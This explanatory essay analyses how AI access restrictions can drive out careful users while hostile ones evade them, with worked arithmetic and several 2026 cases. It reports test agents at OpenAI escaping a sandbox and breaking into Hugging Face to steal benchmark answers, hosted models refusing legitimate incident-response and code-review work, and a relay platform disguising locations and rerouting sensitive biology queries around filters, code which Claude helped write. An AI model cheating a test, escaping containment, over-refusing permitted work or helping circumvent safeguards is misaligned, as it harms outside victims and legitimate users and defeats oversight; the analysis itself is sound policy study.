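# Safety restrictions that select for the least careful users

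## How access limits can change who uses a technology

An access restriction is any rule or filter that limits who may use a technology or what it will do for them. AI companies and governments restrict access to AI models mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. But people who mean no harm then have to prove who they are, wait for approval, reword blocked requests, or go without. A person set on a forbidden use can sometimes avoid these obstacles with a false identity, a reseller or an unrestricted substitute. If many honest users give up and most dishonest ones get around these obstacles, the people who still have the technology will be more dangerous, on average, than those who had it before.

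In July 2026, commercial models refused to help the AI platform Hugging Face study a break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the refusals to the providers' safety filters, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". But some restrictions stop a far larger share of hostile users than of honest ones, and even a restriction that some hostile users evade can reduce harm.

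### Users, models and restrictions

A careful user has a legitimate purpose and follows the rules even when that is a burden, such as a hospital security engineer who stops using a model until the hospital has cleared it. A careless user means no harm but ignores rules and risks when they are inconvenient, such as a programmer who buys cheap access from an unofficial reseller and pastes a client's confidential code into the model. A hostile user intends a harmful or forbidden use, such as fraud or breaking into a network. A careful user who loses access and turns to an unofficial reseller has become a careless one, so a restriction can change the proportion of each type even if nobody stops using the technology.

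Careless users are easy to overlook. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. A restriction could reduce misuse in this sense and still increase the proportion of remaining users who ignore warnings.

How a restriction works depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests), so the provider can log requests, refuse them and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible and puts the leading closed models less than a year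 ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests. Users can also turn an open-weight model into a safety-stripped model, one altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This can take very little skill. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by removing a few lines of code.

Some restrictions on hosted models limit what the models can be used for. A filter checks the request or the model's answer for forbidden content, or the model itself declines. The typical error is a false refusal, which rejects a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A filter can also make the opposite error. Anderljung and Hazell imagine one that blocks any request containing the words "breast stroke" but allows a violent image if the user asks for a horse lying in red liquid. Broader rules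 block more legitimate uses. Their companion post, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives the example of a ban on all text related to violence, which would also stop a model from analysing novels.

Other restrictions limit who can use a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "access restrictions" in this narrower sense, to mean vetting people's identity and trustworthiness before they get a powerful system. The usual tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some Claude users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital driving licences. A region block excludes people because of where they are. Anthropic, for example,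 lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban.

Developers can also delay access. In a staged release, a few people get the model first and others later, or the developer publishes small versions before large ones. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing its language model GPT-2 to release the largest version, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Governments use export controls. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in the 1990s it restricted the export of strong encryption, which led companies to ship weakened "export-grade" versions.

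Different access limits burden different people. False refusals affect anyone whose legitimate work looks like an attack. An ID check affects people who lack the right document or do not want to hand it over. A region block keeps out everyone in the region who will not disguise their location. A staged release delays access for everyone who is not on the first list.

### Adverse selection

Economists call it adverse selection when a change in terms drives out the better members of a group faster than the worse ones, leaving a group that is worse on average. Akerlof (1970) gave the classic account in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are sound or "lemons" (bad cars), but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at one price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer then gets worse, buyers lower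 their bids, and owners of the better remaining cars also withdraw.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Quality, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 3x/2, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The buyer values a car of that quality at 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold at any price.

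Insurance is closer to the case of AI models, because the terms change first and customers leave in response. Akerlof argued that as the price of medical insurance rises, the people who keep buying it are those who are increasingly certain they will need it, so the average health of applicants deteriorates. He used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble getting insurance. He applied the same reasoning to fraud in trade, arguing that people who pass off bad goods as good tend to drive legitimate business out of the market, so the cost of dishonesty includes that lost business as well as what cheated buyers lose.

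AI restrictions can likewise burden some users more than others, even though the provider cannot tell those users apart. A question about how best to hack a certain network might come from a criminal or from a professional hired by the network's owner to test it. A provider that knows nothing else about the two has to apply the same restriction to both, so who gets past it depends on how willing and able each of them is.

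The price mechanism that shrinks used-car and insurance markets does not apply to AI subscriptions. Used-car sales collapse because each good car withdrawn lowers the average quality, which lowers the price, which leads more owners to withdraw. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) describes the insurance counterpart, the "death spiral," in which an insurer sets each premium to cover the average cost of the previous period and the market shrinks until nobody buys. The price of an AI subscription is not tied in this way to the share of hostile subscribers, whose victims are mostly outsiders, so when some careful users leave, nothing automatically pushes out the rest. A provider could start a similar loop by answering each rise in the abuse rate with stricter filters, but it can choose not to, whereas an insurer that refuses to raise its premium loses money on every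 policy.

Theory alone doesn't determine whether selection favors higher-risk or lower-risk people. Einav and Finkelstein report that empirical studies have found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others, and "advantageous selection", where lower-risk customers are more eager to buy, in some. Access restrictions could likewise leave a group of users that is more careful or less careful than before. For example, two weeks of paperwork may deter a bored vandal but not a pharmaceutical chemist with a company lawyer.

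Even a modest inconvenience can change who applies for welfare benefits, and it can screen out the people the benefits are meant for. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser had suggested in 1982 that tiresome application procedures improve targeting, because people with better uses for their time drop out. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examined what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices that had helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of recipients fell by 16 percent, so those who gave up were more likely to have qualified than those who persisted. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. An appendix shows that, in the standard model, a hurdle that mainly takes time can screen out people who have less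 need of the benefit, while one that takes mental effort can screen out those who need it most. The study covers only benefit applicants, so it doesn't directly show how many careful or careless users an AI restriction deters.

### When the mix gets worse

The condition for this to happen with AI models is simple to write down. Suppose that C careful users and H hostile users have some capability before a restriction (careless users can wait). The exit rate, e, is the share of careful users who lose or give up access because of the restriction. The retained-access rate, r, is the share of hostile users who still have roughly equivalent capability afterwards. They may have slipped past the restriction, switched to a substitute, or bought from a relay service, a reseller that passes requests to a hosted model through accounts its customers do not own. Then (1 − e)C careful users and rH hostile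 users remain, and the hostile share is

rH / (rH + (1 − e)C).

The restriction changes the number of hostile users per careful user from H/C to H/C multiplied by r/(1 − e). The hostile share therefore rises exactly when r is greater than 1 − e, meaning that the restriction removes a larger fraction of the careful users than of the hostile ones. The sizes of the two groups don't affect whether the hostile share rises or falls.

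In a hypothetical example, a service has 9,900 careful users and 100 hostile ones, so 1.00 percent are hostile. A new check makes 20 percent of the careful users leave, and 7,920 stay. If 90 percent of the hostile users keep their access, the hostile share rises to 1.12 percent, even though the number of hostile users falls from 100 to 90. If only half of them keep access, the share falls to 0.63 percent. The share stays at 1.00 percent if 80 percent of the hostile users keep access, because the same percentage of careful users stays.

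The two rates have to refer to the same pool of people. If r includes hostile users who have moved to an open-weight model, then careful users who have moved to an equally good one should also count as having access. Otherwise, the comparison makes the restriction look worse than it is. Counting only the provider's own customers makes the restriction look better than it is, because it leaves out hostile users who have moved elsewhere and still have the same capability.

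Both rates also depend on when they are measured. Commey models a restriction as a delay in which sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time until they have an adequate substitute, whether they build it, steal it, buy it through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the expected share that has one after t years is 1 − exp(−λt). Nobody has measured these rates, but Commey uses 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders as an illustration. After one year, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute; after three years, 94 and 88 percent would. The restriction worsens the mix throughout, but the gap narrows. In a contrary case, Commey uses rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Only 18 percent of adversaries would then have a substitute after a year, against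 78 percent of defenders, and the restriction improves the mix. Commey proves that, over time and with later years discounted, restriction favours adversaries exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders' rate.

Anderljung and Hazell make a related comparison, but measure value instead of counting users. Their Targetedness Ratio compares the percentage of legitimate value that a restriction destroys with the percentage of harm that it prevents. This can give a different result from counting users, for instance when the few careful users who leave were doing the most important work. Anderljung and Hazell grant that restrictions "risk reducing use more than misuse", but still think they are warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough and a reasonably targeted restriction is available.

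### Why a worse mix need not mean more harm

In the invented example, the number of hostile users fell while their share of all users rose. If each hostile user does the same damage and careful users have no effect on it, total harm fell by 10 percent even though hostile users made up a larger share. Under these assumptions, a restriction that stops even one hostile user reduces harm, however many careful users it drives away.

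Careful users often do protect others. They find flaws in software, repair them and warn people. Suppose that this work halves the harm when all of them are active, and that the protection shrinks in proportion as they leave:

harm = hostile users × (1 − 0.5 × fraction of careful users still active).

Before the restriction, 100 hostile users each do 0.5 units of harm, for a total of 50. Once 20 percent of the careful users have left, each hostile user does 0.6 units of harm. Total harm then depends on r.

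| Invented case | Careful users | Hostile users | Hostile share | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% | 50 |
| e = 20%, r = 90% | 7,920 | 90 | 1.12% | 54 |
| e = 20%, r = 82% | 7,920 | 82 | 1.02% | 49 |
| e = 20%, r = 50% | 7,920 | 50 | 0.63% | 30 |

Harm breaks even when r, the share of hostile users who keep access, is 83 percent, slightly above the 80 percent at which the mix of users starts to worsen. Between those two values, the restriction raises the hostile share but still reduces harm. A restriction can also lower the hostile share and increase harm. If careful users prevent 80 percent of the harm instead of half, and 70 percent of hostile users keep access, the hostile share falls to 0.88 percent while harm rises from 20 units to about 25. Showing that a restriction has worsened the mix of users therefore does not show that it has done more harm than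 good. That conclusion requires evidence of how many hostile users the restriction stopped and how much protection was lost when careful users left.

Evaluating the restriction also requires an estimate of how much the 1,980 careful users who left would have benefited from the model, which the harm figure omits. A restriction can reduce harm and still leave people worse off overall if the lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented.

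Commey divides hostile users into sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to pursue substitutes, and opportunistic ones, who are enabled mainly by easy public access. For the opportunists r may be close to zero, so a restriction that barely inconveniences a state agency could stop most amateurs. The benefit depends on how much harm the amateurs do. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Controlled access came out best in 2.5 percent of cases when the assumed level of opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

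The same calculation applies to careless users if H is replaced by their number and r by the share of them who keep access. These users do damage by accident, by leaking data or failing to check output. If they ignore a rule that careful users obey, they also become a larger share of the remaining users.

### Three views and the facts that divide them

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some argue that restrictions backfire because careful users obey them while hostile users keep using the technology. Part of the AI industry leans this way about open-weight models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the signatories of a letter urging the US government not to ban such models, and that dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber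 defence.

Others hold that an imperfect restriction still helps if it stops opportunists and slows down the rest. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting access to models that can design toxins is worthwhile because fewer people would be able to cause harm, even though rogue actors might train their own models.

A third view is that providers should verify users and give those who pass capabilities withheld from the general public. This arrangement, called verified access, addresses the cause of the problem because it lets providers tell careful users from careless ones. Akerlof pointed to the licensing of doctors and lawyers as a remedy of that kind. The danger is that providers will grant access too narrowly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes tiers of access for cybersecurity, describes the risk of an "offensive overhang" in which defenders lack the newest capabilities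 while leading states and industry projects advance rapidly. Small security firms and independent researchers may have the skill to use a model well but no institution to vouch for them.

The disagreement is largely about facts, including the sizes of e and r. The quantity e includes both people whom a rule locks out and people who could comply but do not bother. Commey lists the probability that provider controls block legitimate defensive work, and the time it takes to get an exception, among the quantities still unmeasured. The quantity r is harder to observe because successful evaders have good reason to look like ordinary customers.

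The quality of the substitutes affects both rates. Limits at one company have less effect if customers can turn to what *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls "less scrupulous service providers", or can download something nearly as good. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. But not everyone who can download such a model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which favours well-funded users of either type.

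The effect of a restriction also depends on whether anyone can still monitor the users it displaces. On a hosted model, the provider can study a hostile user's logs, close the account or alert the police. A relay service makes those logs harder to trace to individual users, because it sends many customers' requests through accounts that belong to none of them. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the provider has no record of its use.

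## The view that restrictions drive out careful users first

Many of those who argue most forcefully that access restrictions backfire work in computer security, where defending a network involves much of the same work as attacking one. A safety filter on a hosted model has access to the text of a request, and perhaps the account's history, but not the user's purpose, which in security is hard to tell from the text. Someone investigating a break-in has to submit the malicious programs and commands that the intruder left behind. According to an article in SC Media, a security trade publication, real incident data contains malware, code that exploits software flaws, suspicious commands and stolen credentials. A provider may block any of these, so a filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop many defenders.

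When the model refuses a request from a company's security team, the team usually has to accept it, because it uses an account in the company's name and has agreed to the provider's terms of service. An attacker can lie, open another account or download an open-weight model, and has no contract to protect. As Hugging Face put it after its own break-in, "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". Tightening the filter therefore raises e, the share of careful users who lose access, while r, the share of hostile users who keep equivalent capability, stays close to 1. If r is exactly 1, the restriction prevents no harm, so nothing offsets the loss of defenders. The argument can still hold if r is somewhat lower, because losing defenders makes each remaining attacker more damaging.

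Providers also have reasons to keep tightening restrictions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration had received reports that Fable's limits on cyber tasks were vulnerable to a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about that model's cyber safeguards. A provider whose filter wrongly turns away a hospital's security team risks losing a customer, a much smaller penalty than having a model's release blocked or restricted.

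### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of this view have relied heavily on one incident, which began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on. The other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other copies.

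Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents (models working on their own over many steps) improvised a message board inside a service that supplied them with software packages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved group. A monitoring tool picked up unusual activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

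From 8 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, might store the answers to their tasks. The agents broke into the company's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

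Hugging Face's alarm system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company removed the intruder and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the incident on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

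### What the refusals cost

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, which blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from the later timeline that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". The consultancy noze adds, in its summary *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

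The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The model helped decode material the agents had encrypted and build a tool for reading the logs. According to noze, decoding recovered four times as many secrets as a simple search of the logs.

One clear benefit of the switch, Hugging Face points out, was that the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's own systems, which would not have been the case with a hosted model. The company also says that AI analysis took hours where the work would usually take days. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-research group, says that changing models delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives the length of the delay. The refusals came after Hugging Face's own system had raised the alarm, so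 they delayed the reconstruction of the attack, not its detection. The reconstruction still mattered because the team used it to identify which credentials the agents had touched and which apparent damage was only a decoy.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Four days later, Boudier (2026) published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on the company's site. Rob T. Lee drew the same lesson in a post for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee helped write a post-mortem of the incident for heads of security, and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it accordingly.

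### What the incident can show about selection

The attacker was a model that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI had turned the filters off itself. On 16 July Hugging Face wrongly supposed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. No hostile user evaded an access restriction, so the incident provides no evidence about r.

The agents had a prototype running without its usual safeguards, which no customer could buy. OpenAI says that the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and that an automatic reviewer available to customers would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. In a preliminary experiment, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding tool, could reduce its tendency to break into systems outside its task to less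 than one percent of the original level. OpenAI ran all these checks on its own products after the event, and the Codex experiment concerns a model that strays by itself, not one whose user wants it to attack. But the results give some reason to think that an attacker limited to commercial products would have had a harder time.

The incident is better evidence about careful users, since it documents a serious false refusal. But Hugging Face is an unusual case. It lost the use of hosted models for this work but found a working substitute, so it adds nothing to e if substitutes count for both groups alike. Cisco Talos explains that others might not manage this, because Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and most organisations lack its expertise. The defenders who would raise e are teams with no spare processors and nobody who knows how to run GLM-5.2.

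Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a more ordinary case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He asked two commercial coding tools, one running on Fable 5 and the other on GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of OpenWorker, an AI assistant he had helped create. One of them stopped early, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. Such a handoff can be a deliberate policy. Soni and Singh report for Reuters that Fable 5 routes cybersecurity queries to an older model. Ng's team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

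Ng writes that he sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker is open source, so anyone can download the code and send the same request, and the filter could not distinguish the owners' request from anyone else's. Removing the refusal would have helped Ng's team fix the flaws, but it would also have helped a stranger exploit them. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how easily the stranger could have got the same list of flaws elsewhere.

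### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction defenders face when safeguards built to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand, and the time this takes can't be recovered during a live attack.

Few security teams can afford to build and run a leading model, so most rent one from a handful of providers. Talos thinks some refusals were worth tolerating until a few months before the incident, because hosted models were so much better at reasoning and writing code. Open-weight models then closed most of the gap, while new hosted models such as Fable arrived with stronger cyber skills and tighter safeguards. Defenders who use hosted models now face more refusals for a smaller advantage over open-weight models.

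It proposes what it calls operational sovereignty, in which the organisation using a model, rather than the provider, decides what the model may do. A team can host a model itself, but the processors may take months to arrive and the work requires specialists most teams do not employ. It can rent computing capacity for a model of its choice, but dedicated capacity is often scarce and shared capacity may bring the provider's filters back. A cheaper option is to keep the hosted model for daily work and automatically pass any refused request to a smaller, unrestricted one. The most speculative idea is for a whole industry to pay for a shared model, but its members would have to agree on the model's rules and might all need it at once.

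If the cheaper arrangement works, the safety penalty shrinks to the cost of maintaining a second model. That would help defenders, but it would also weaken the case for loosening hosted models, because a team with a working fallback loses little when the main model refuses. The case remains strong for teams that cannot maintain a second model. Talos also advises security managers to record how often their models refuse, though it gives no such figures. A refusal rate only partly measures the damage, because after the same refusal one analyst may reword the request and lose a few minutes, while another may give up on the tool and lose all the help it could have provided.

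### Teaching AI agents to hack

In February 2026, five months before the incident, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need offensive skills of their own. They reasoned that skilled labour has been scarce, so attackers have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on many. An AI agent can tailor its approach to each of thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. Most attempts may fail, but each costs so little that a few successes are enough to make a profit.

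They then explain why they expect each of the usual safeguards to fail. Developers can remove examples of attacks from the training data, but a model that reasons well about software can work out an attack it has never read about. They can train the model to refuse, but someone who has the weights can undo this with a small amount of further training. Filters check individual requests and answers, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Access controls stop being effective once people can download an equivalent model, and a restricted model may leak.

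Under the proposal, researchers would build tests that cover every stage of an attack and train agents to discover unknown flaws instead of following fixed scripts. These agents would work only inside audited "cyber ranges", replicas of real systems with strict limits on network access. Their findings would go into separate defensive agents that detect and repair flaws, and developers could release these defensive agents widely.

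Zhuo and colleagues would keep some restrictions. They would lock away the most dangerous agents, release capabilities in tiers and perhaps limit the most advanced attack skills to authorised users, a form of verified access. They object that AI developers rely on making models harmless when defenders need to know what a harmful model can do.

Like the proposed cyber ranges, OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep powerful agents off the internet, but they escaped through the service that gave them software packages. A range without such a connection would be harder to escape but a less realistic copy of a working network, and realism is part of the plan. An accident in one of these ranges could harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk, as happened to Hugging Face.

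### The case for open-weight models

Advocates of open-weight models draw a broader conclusion from the same events. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that might get their accounts flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". A small firm is more likely than a large bank to have to accept a provider's standard filter, because the bank may be able to negotiate an exception. Delangue's company is built around open models, which gives him a commercial interest in this argument, and he already opposed restrictions on such models before the break-in.

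Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting people or to help with clearly criminal acts. He would still emphasize responsible use more than making the model itself safe, and compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mainly on who holds it. Relying on responsible use is a particular problem for open-weight models. Someone has to be able to notice bad use, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't.

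David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, sees no reason for American models to refuse tasks that Chinese models will do, because refusing only makes American companies less competitive. Soni and Singh report a wider fear that these refusals could drive customers toward Chinese companies. This would be a form of selection between providers, in which the American company would lose its security-minded customers and any chance to learn from how they work.

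Critics reply that open release is much harder to correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a company can at least repair a hosted model after someone finds a jailbreak. In the same article, a critic says Delangue overstates the case when he claims that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai itself announced in August that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

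### Do attackers lose nothing?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that restrictions leave attackers unaffected. Cisco Talos states that adversaries face no safety penalty, and Delangue says that they "obviously don't respect any guardrails", but neither offers a measurement. Zhuo and colleagues assume the claim is true, in effect setting r at 1, by describing an attacker who has the best available agents, either through a provider or on a private machine.

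They consider whether attackers might avoid AI agents as too costly or unreliable, and they answer with historical examples. Phishing kits, for instance, worked badly at first but still spread among criminals because they made attacks cheaper. This is a good reason to expect attackers to adopt imperfect AI tools, but it doesn't show how much more damage they would do with the better tools that a restriction keeps from them.

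There is some evidence that hackers are interested in the substitutes. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Graphistry, a security company, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. The forum discussions don't show how many attacks used the model. They also fit poorly with Talos's statement that attackers don't need to jailbreak anything, because GLM-5.2 evidently has some safeguards, though apparently weak ones.

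Attackers can also stay on hosted models and defeat their filters. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled attacker using those models at the time of the tests may have lost very little. r can fall again each time a company patches a jailbreak, without any new restriction on careful users.

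An attacker who moves to an open-weight model loses some capability, since even the best of these models lag some months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Criminals also face the obstacles that Talos lists for defenders who want to host a model, such as scarce processors, high initial costs and a shortage of specialists. Talos says that providers banned state-sponsored groups, which then moved to self-hosted models. If so, their earlier use of hosted models suggests that they found these better or more convenient and that the ban set them back.

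The same lag affects defenders who fall back on open-weight models. If a filter pushes both sides onto GLM-5.2, both have a weaker tool than before, and neither gains an advantage from the model itself. The restriction favours attackers only if they can switch more easily than defenders, which is plausible. An attacker chooses when to strike and can spend weeks preparing a model, while a defender may not discover until after a break-in that the hosted model refuses to help. A company may also need its lawyers' approval before it runs a Chinese model on sensitive data. Security teams that follow Hugging Face's advice to prepare in advance can remove much of this disadvantage, but a small firm with no security staff probably can't.

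## The view that imperfect barriers still reduce harm

Supporters of access restrictions mostly accept that a skilled and patient attacker can get around them. They argue that many other hostile users can't, and that those who do often end up with a weaker tool or are monitored. Google DeepMind's stated aim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is to keep bad actors from getting "enough access to dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm", which is compatible with a few successful jailbreaks.

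Anderljung and Hazell treat access as the first stage of their "Misuse Chain", in which a person obtains a capability, uses it to do harm, and may then face consequences. With faked pornography, for example, a company can stop its image generator from producing sexual images, a social network can keep the pictures from spreading, and the police can prosecute whoever made them. Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later measures where they work, because these burden fewer legitimate users. On this reasoning, restricting access makes most sense for harms that nobody could contain afterwards, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

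### Small obstacles and impatient users

The retained-access rate, r, is an average over the users Commey calls sophisticated and those he calls opportunistic. If most hostile users are opportunists who give up after one refusal, r can be low even though every sophisticated user gets through.

Filters are best at catching people who don't try to hide what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes cases its investigators found, says that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated. More capable users make their requests look like ordinary research.

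Persistence matters as well as skill, because a weak barrier can stop most people who try once and still let through many who keep going. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of prompt-injection attacks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards, at about half when the attacker has ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of working, someone who gave up after one refusal would succeed about 7 percent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, and some requests are easier than others. The figures also describe skilled attackers, so an amateur might do worse.

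Developers also combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. The model may refuse, a separate filter may block the answer, and staff may later notice a pattern and close the account. If each of these missed 30 percent of hostile requests, and their failures were unrelated, 2.7 percent would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice the failures are often related. For example, a hostile request that looks like honest vaccine research may get past all three. A person who switches to an unrestricted model also avoids all of these safeguards.

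Stopping amateurs matters more if AI lets them do serious damage, and Anthropic has found signs that it does. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a team of specialists a year earlier. But the same cases count against the argument that imperfect barriers reduce harm, because all of the attackers had gained access. The political hacker used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software send requests to a hosted model.

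Obstacles also stop deterring people once someone skilled has removed them. It may take an expert to discover a jailbreak or strip a model of its safeguards, but after that other people only have to find the result. Anthropic notes that free software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of what they need for an automated attack. The effect on amateurs is therefore likely to be largest soon after a new capability appears, before someone has packaged a way around the restriction.

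The effect is hard to measure because people who give up leave little trace. The DeepMind researchers say testers can measure how difficult it is to extract a dangerous capability from a model, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### What a provider can see

On a hosted model, a refused request can also be the provider's first sign that an account needs investigating.

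Anthropic's September account describes five cases in which working scientists used its model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company withholds the names of institutions, countries and most of the biological agents, and it does not claim that anyone meant harm. The scientists had clearly got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain regions, so they were hostile users in the sense that their use was forbidden. But some of them may have had entirely peaceful aims, since the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus.

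In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The filter had stopped every exchange about the application, but the combination of this research and a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent their traffic through computers in the United States to disguise their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected.

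The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. One of their automated tests checked that these questions did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had told it was a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. Because the platform now handled refusals automatically, refusals could no longer discourage its customers.

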